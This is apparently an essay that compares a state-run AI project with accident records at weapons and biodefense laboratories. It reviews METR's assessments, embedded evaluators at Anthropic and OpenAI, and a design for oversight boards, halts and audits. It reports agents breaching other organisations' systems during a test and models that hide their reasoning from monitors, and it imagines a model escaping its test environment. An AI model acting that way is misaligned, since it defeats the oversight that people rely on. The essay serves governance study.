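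METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that as of July 2026 its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behavior that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

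A defender of Los Alamos could say that its safety margins had kept the violations from causing harm. According to METR, Anthropic's safety margin was largely the limited capabilities of its models, and the company's business is to increase those capabilities.

The reviews also had limits similar to those Los Alamos's inspectors faced. For the October review, METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or cut any part of it, though it did neither. METR got far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic could redact anything not public, and METR could say whether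 the redactions mattered. In a companion assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster.

That may well be a good reason, but it is also the sort of reason a weapons program gives, and in both cases the public has to trust a reviewer who has seen things nobody else can check. Redaction does not always matter so much. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been left out of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

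Neither METR nor the safety board that monitors Los Alamos can stop the work it reviews. METR has less formal power than the board because it needs companies' agreement to get access. But it may currently be learning more, because the Department of Energy has been refusing the board's requests for information.

### Yudkowsky's comparison with Chernobyl

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants the world to stop building superintelligence, argued that even Chernobyl's operators worked to a higher standard than AI companies do. He was replying to comparisons between AI and nuclear disasters.

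Part of this is convincing. Chernobyl's designers understood what happens inside a reactor. The staff at Ignalina who found the flaw in the control rods could explain it and say when it would be dangerous, and the chief design engineer knew how to fix it. AI developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does, so they have trouble knowing which conditions to avoid. Chernobyl also had a regulator, though a weak one, whose job was to enforce rules written for reactors.

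The comparison is less fair on how bad news is shared. Nobody had told Chernobyl's operators what went wrong near Leningrad, whereas OpenAI published a technical report on Hugging Face that anyone at a rival company could read, about a month after the breach. None of the AI testing accidents described above is known to have killed anyone. Yudkowsky could answer that this is luck, or that the models were still too weak to do worse, and METR's October review gives him some support.

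If Yudkowsky is right, his reply refutes the fifth premise, because the companies would be poor custodians too. But it doesn't support Aschenbrenner's case, because Chernobyl was a state project. Yudkowsky concludes that neither states nor companies should build the AI.

### Military use without state ownership

People often object that a state AI project would drift toward military work, a worry that was separate from accidents in the older cases. Recent events suggest that private companies also drift this way, without being nationalized. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That July the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*.

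Anthropic accepted military and intelligence work but would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected in early 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company if it did not accept his terms. In response, Senators Warren and Kim said in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the law for emergencies and national security. Ackerman wants to use the same law to take the companies away from their owners. He worries about how closely the industry is tied to the security services, but his plan would give the models to the government that employs those services.

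Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, partly agreed with both sides. In a post that Asia Times excerpted, he granted that it seems wrong for a private company to set policy for the armed forces and that the military should probably refuse such terms. But he described the government's conduct as part of a "death rattle of the old republic." A military that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else.

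Private ownership did not keep Anthropic out of military work. By June 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* But because it was privately owned, the company could refuse particular uses, and the public could follow the resulting dispute. The directors of the Soviet anti-plague institutes had neither advantage, and most of them did not know what there was to refuse. Still, a refusal may achieve little. As Bostrom points out, if one company declines to make a profitable product, a competitor may make it instead.

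The state can also decide what happens to a model without owning it. In 2026 the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited. The Cairo Review describes officials, intelligence agencies and a cloud provider improvising the decision, and concludes that "soft nationalization is already underway." On that view, the choice between a state project and private companies is already out of date, and it may soon be hard to say which the United States has.

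The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is one of the clearer examples of state-directed AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with the department's data and supercomputers, and the order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The department runs both civilian science laboratories and the weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos. National security was among the mission's publicly stated aims from the beginning, unlike Biopreparat's military purpose, so using its models in weapons work would not depart from its original purpose. PF-4 may offer a more relevant lesson, because the same department both wanted the output and supervised safety there.

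### Where the analogy breaks down

The fourth premise, that AI is enough like weapons and pathogens for the comparison to hold, is the hardest to test. Some differences strengthen the case for a state project, while others make the accident record less useful as evidence for either side.

A thief can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by copying them. The original stays in place, so the theft doesn't leave a gap in the inventory as a missing plutonium core would if the records were accurate, and nobody can get the copy back. Secrecy therefore has a protective value in AI that it did not have at Sverdlovsk, where hiding the leak protected only the army. The risk of theft is also Aschenbrenner's best argument for a state project, since the government has more experience than any startup in keeping out foreign spies.

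Experience does not guarantee security, though. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union despite the project's strict secrecy. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single government project to be harder to steal from but also a more tempting target, and they do not know which effect would be larger. Better security would also leave fewer outsiders able to notice mistakes.

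AI failures may also spread in a way that most of the older accidents could not. The Thresher accident involved one submarine, and the anthrax cloud from Compound 19 killed sheep 50 kilometers away but then dispersed. A fault in a model is present in every copy, and thousands of organizations may be using those copies on the same day. The closest parallels are accidents in which a laboratory shipped a bad product, such as Cutter's vaccine and Dugway's anthrax. Cutter could recall its doses. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, perhaps faster than Cutter could carry out a recall, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

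In the Hugging Face case, the breach spread between organizations during the test. The agents also got into a customer account at another company and into OpenAI's internal systems. Keeping people away from the site would have saved most of those who died at Baikonur, but it would not stop a breach like this from spreading.

AI models are also harder to test than pipe joints. The Navy can test a joint at a known pressure, and the joint can't behave differently because it is being inspected. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write out a misleading version of it for the monitors. If so, a good test result could mean either that a model is safe or that it has learned what testers look for. Dugway's certificates were wrong because the test was poor, but AI tests might become less reliable as the models improve, whoever runs the laboratory.

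AI developers have one advantage over the older laboratories, which is that they can record almost everything a model does during a test. Anthropic went back and found an accident from seven months earlier, whereas the CDC never learned exactly what its flu scientist had done in those 51 minutes. The records are useful only if someone looks in the right place, which Anthropic did not do the first time.

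The last difference is that the Navy and Los Alamos could survive their accidents and learn from them. The Navy created SUBSAFE after 129 people had died, and Los Alamos moved its criticality experiments to remote control after two men had died. Some AI researchers fear an accident that nobody would survive. One of Anthropic's senior researchers, whom Ackerman quotes, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The history of weapons laboratories can't confirm or refute that estimate. But if the danger is anywhere near that large, a record like the Navy's, with one terrible loss followed by decades of care, would not be good enough for a government or a company.

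## Which safeguards a state AI project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives the most detailed design for a safer state project. The design assumes that the US government directly controls the development of artificial general intelligence, but she takes no position on whether it should or will. Her seven safety features draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The interviews provide informed opinion, and nobody has tried the whole design. But several features come from older industries, and the accidents at government weapons and biodefense laboratories are a rough test of them.

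### Reporting and dissent

Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, each time the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. Reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, and two teams that check on safety. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

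A report that falls due automatically does not depend on the kind of judgment that failed in the CDC's flu laboratory, where a team leader decided that no report was necessary and the agency's top managers heard nothing for almost seven weeks. The list of capabilities that trigger a report is less reliable. The CDC's guidance did not mention unauthorized transfers, and the AI list will have gaps too, because new models sometimes surprise their developers. Under a deadline, people would probably argue about whether a result counted. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting to be well below the threshold for stopping, which should help, because a report that only informs people is easier to send.

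A dissent channel would let staff object if they thought the project was doing something dangerous. Some government agencies have channels that require leaders to do little more than listen. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the dispute and makes a decision, which the employee can appeal. She would also let a surrogate argue the case so that the employee could stay anonymous.

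In 1989, Gennady Lepyoshkin, the director at Stepnogorsk, could appeal only to the man ordering the virus test. Such a panel would have helped him, but only if the test had to wait for its decision. Anonymity would also give little protection if only three people had seen the result in question. Nor does a reporting channel guarantee that managers will listen. The Department of Energy has one, but it has not fixed the safety problems at Los Alamos.

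Legal protection is also uncertain. The federal office that handles whistleblower cases says nobody has tested whether the law covers people who use dissent channels. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests Congress could instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

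### Who can stop a training run

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by calling one designated person. Senior staff would take turns in this role and stay away from the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee who called might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can stop the line by pulling a cable.

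The officers at Baikonur did not feel able to enforce the existing rules against Nedelin, which is a discouraging precedent. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule is somewhat stronger because the first halt needs nobody's agreement, but after that, the people who want to wait have to persuade their superiors. She accepts this limit because a spy or saboteur could also use the power to stop work.

Her checkpoints shift the burden of proof to the technical team, which would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training began and again after its first phase. The team would need another before staff used the model internally or gave it access to more systems. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. SUBSAFE is similar in that the Navy will not certify a part without evidence. Under such a rule, Nedelin's team would have had to show that it was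 safe to repair a leaking rocket with its tanks full.

But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. She concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause and should prepare to do so. A government that had set up the project to win a race, though, would be strongly tempted to accept a weaker safety case. As she points out, the project would have no American competitors, but it would still be competing with China.

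### The board and the auditors

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject large training runs and some internal uses of the resulting models. She suggests copying the appointment rules of the nuclear safety board that reviews Los Alamos. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. Her board would have much more power than the nuclear board, which can only advise. If the supermajority needed to approve a safety case meant four votes out of five, the president's party could not approve one alone.

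Requiring approval would also give the president a good reason to fill empty seats. Los Alamos has kept working while the nuclear board lacks a quorum, but if the law required an AI board's approval, losing its quorum would stop the project at the next checkpoint. The president might choose compliant members, though, and could find them easily because experts disagree widely about the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would therefore choose members for their knowledge of those risks rather than their general standing in the field.

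Two teams would work below the board. One, an audit team, would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. At Dugway, that job would have included examining how the lab made its dead anthrax, which inspectors there never did.

A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no say in the response. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this separation because people who have decided to go ahead may understate the risk. At Pirbright, Merial's site director was also its lead safety officer. Under a deadline, the risk team would be easier to ignore than the auditors, because there is no established method for making such estimates and a director could dismiss a high one as guesswork. The auditors would be in a stronger position if they worked for a special inspector general, whom Congress could empower to demand records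 and hear from whistleblowers.

The project would also need a separate office to track rival countries' progress, because the people building the AI might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Some Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks. Biopreparat's scientists relied on the KGB alone for information about their American rivals.

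### A dangerous result a week before a deadline

Suppose a classified project has promised the president that its new model will start helping the project's researchers on the 15th. On the 8th, while the model is still in training, an engineer finds that it can escape its test environment.

Without these safeguards, an engineer who sees a model escape during a test tells her team leader, whose job is to deliver the model on the 15th. He asks her to repeat the test. The model stays contained twice, then escapes again on the third try. On the 11th the program manager hears about "an anomaly in testing," and by the 13th it is one line in the director's status report. Another team saw something similar in the spring, but she has no clearance for that team's work. She could go to prison for calling a reporter. The model goes into use on schedule. If nothing bad happens, the next engineer who sees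 an escape will hear that it has happened before and was fine.

With these safeguards, escaping is on the list of incidents that must be reported, so her report also goes to the board, the auditors and the risk team on the 8th. She calls the designated person, who stops the training run. Her team leader thinks she has misread the logs. A panel that does not work for him decides whether he is right, and if he is, the project loses a few days. The auditors can see both teams' results and connect them. The team cannot write a convincing safety case in a week, two of the five board members vote no, and the project misses its deadline.

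The director then calls the president, who wants the model anyway. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the president can order a halt, but the board has the final say on resuming. The president could ask Congress to change the law, or could order someone to restart the run. That order would be illegal, but hardly anyone outside the building would know about it, and stopping it would take an employee willing to refuse. Gerchik was in that position with Nedelin. The safeguards still help a good deal, because a busy team leader can no longer override the engineer, and doing so now takes a president who is prepared to break the law.

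### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Private companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR now had access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their conclusions but can make them redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says some of the evidence could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so METR sees it and the public gets METR's reasoning.

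The public may not see much of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and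 reward. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

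Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that all this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

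The rule about employees is the most worrying of these limits, because a worker with bad news about a manager may not want the company in the conversation. Still, even limited access inside the company is an improvement over testing only finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

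A harsher critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is weak, because a bank cannot remove the supervisors its regulator places there.

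### Could inspectors do this in a secret project?

The government already lets inspectors into secret programs. The nuclear safety board's staff work at Los Alamos and publish reports on PF-4 that disclose accidents, such as a glovebox fire, without revealing how to make a plutonium core. A state AI project could likewise give security clearances to people from METR or Apollo. But Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the project might already have drafted most of the AI companies' employees, which would leave fewer experts outside it.

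Besides entering the building, these inspectors would need to see the records and the models and talk freely with the staff. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but a data center contains no physical trace of whether a computation was allowed, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out in discussing treaties. A government could give inspectors all of this access, and more than OpenAI has granted.

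Inspectors would find it harder to publish their findings about a classified project. Anthropic's right to redact comes from an agreement, and METR can tell readers when Anthropic has used it. In a classified project, officials would decide what was secret, and an inspector who disagreed and published anyway could go to prison. Congress could write something like Apollo's terms into law, so that officials could not hide a finding just because it was unfavorable and inspectors could always say that something important was missing. The reports that the Defense Department's inspector general sends to Congress twice a year are a partial precedent. They become public within 60 days, without any material that could threaten national security.

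Even with such a law, the public would be taking a lot on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards through opaque judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An AI inspector who calls a model safe is mostly giving an opinion, unlike a Navy inspector who passes a pipe joint. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. So secrecy would probably harm an AI project more than it harms the Navy. Giving security clearances to several groups that tend to disagree with one another would reduce some of that harm.

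### Who would enforce the findings?

If evaluators find something alarming at a private company, the government can step in. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) observes that a government has far more force than a company and can take it over if necessary, but that a government-led project is not under the same constraints. The note still prefers a government-led project if the first project to succeed might end up ruling the world, because democracies have more experience than companies in governing political power. That may be a good reason to want a state project, but inspectors would still need somewhere to take a complaint.

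The government sometimes enforces safety rules against itself, as when the CDC closed the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick. But that was a dispute between two agencies, mostly before the pandemic gave politicians a reason to hurry. A project to beat China in AI would have the president's attention from its first day, so it would probably be harder to close. Fining it would only move public money between agencies, as at Dugway. An inspector general could complain to Congress, but the president can dismiss inspectors general.

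Congress would be in the best position to enforce the board's findings because it controls the money. It could make funding for each stage of training depend on the board's approval, so a project that ignored the board would run out of money without anyone having to sue. Members of Congress and their staff would need clearances to verify that approval, and many more members would need them than knew about the Manhattan Project. A president could still break this law, but officials would have to sign off on illegal payments, which are harder to hide than an order to restart a training run.
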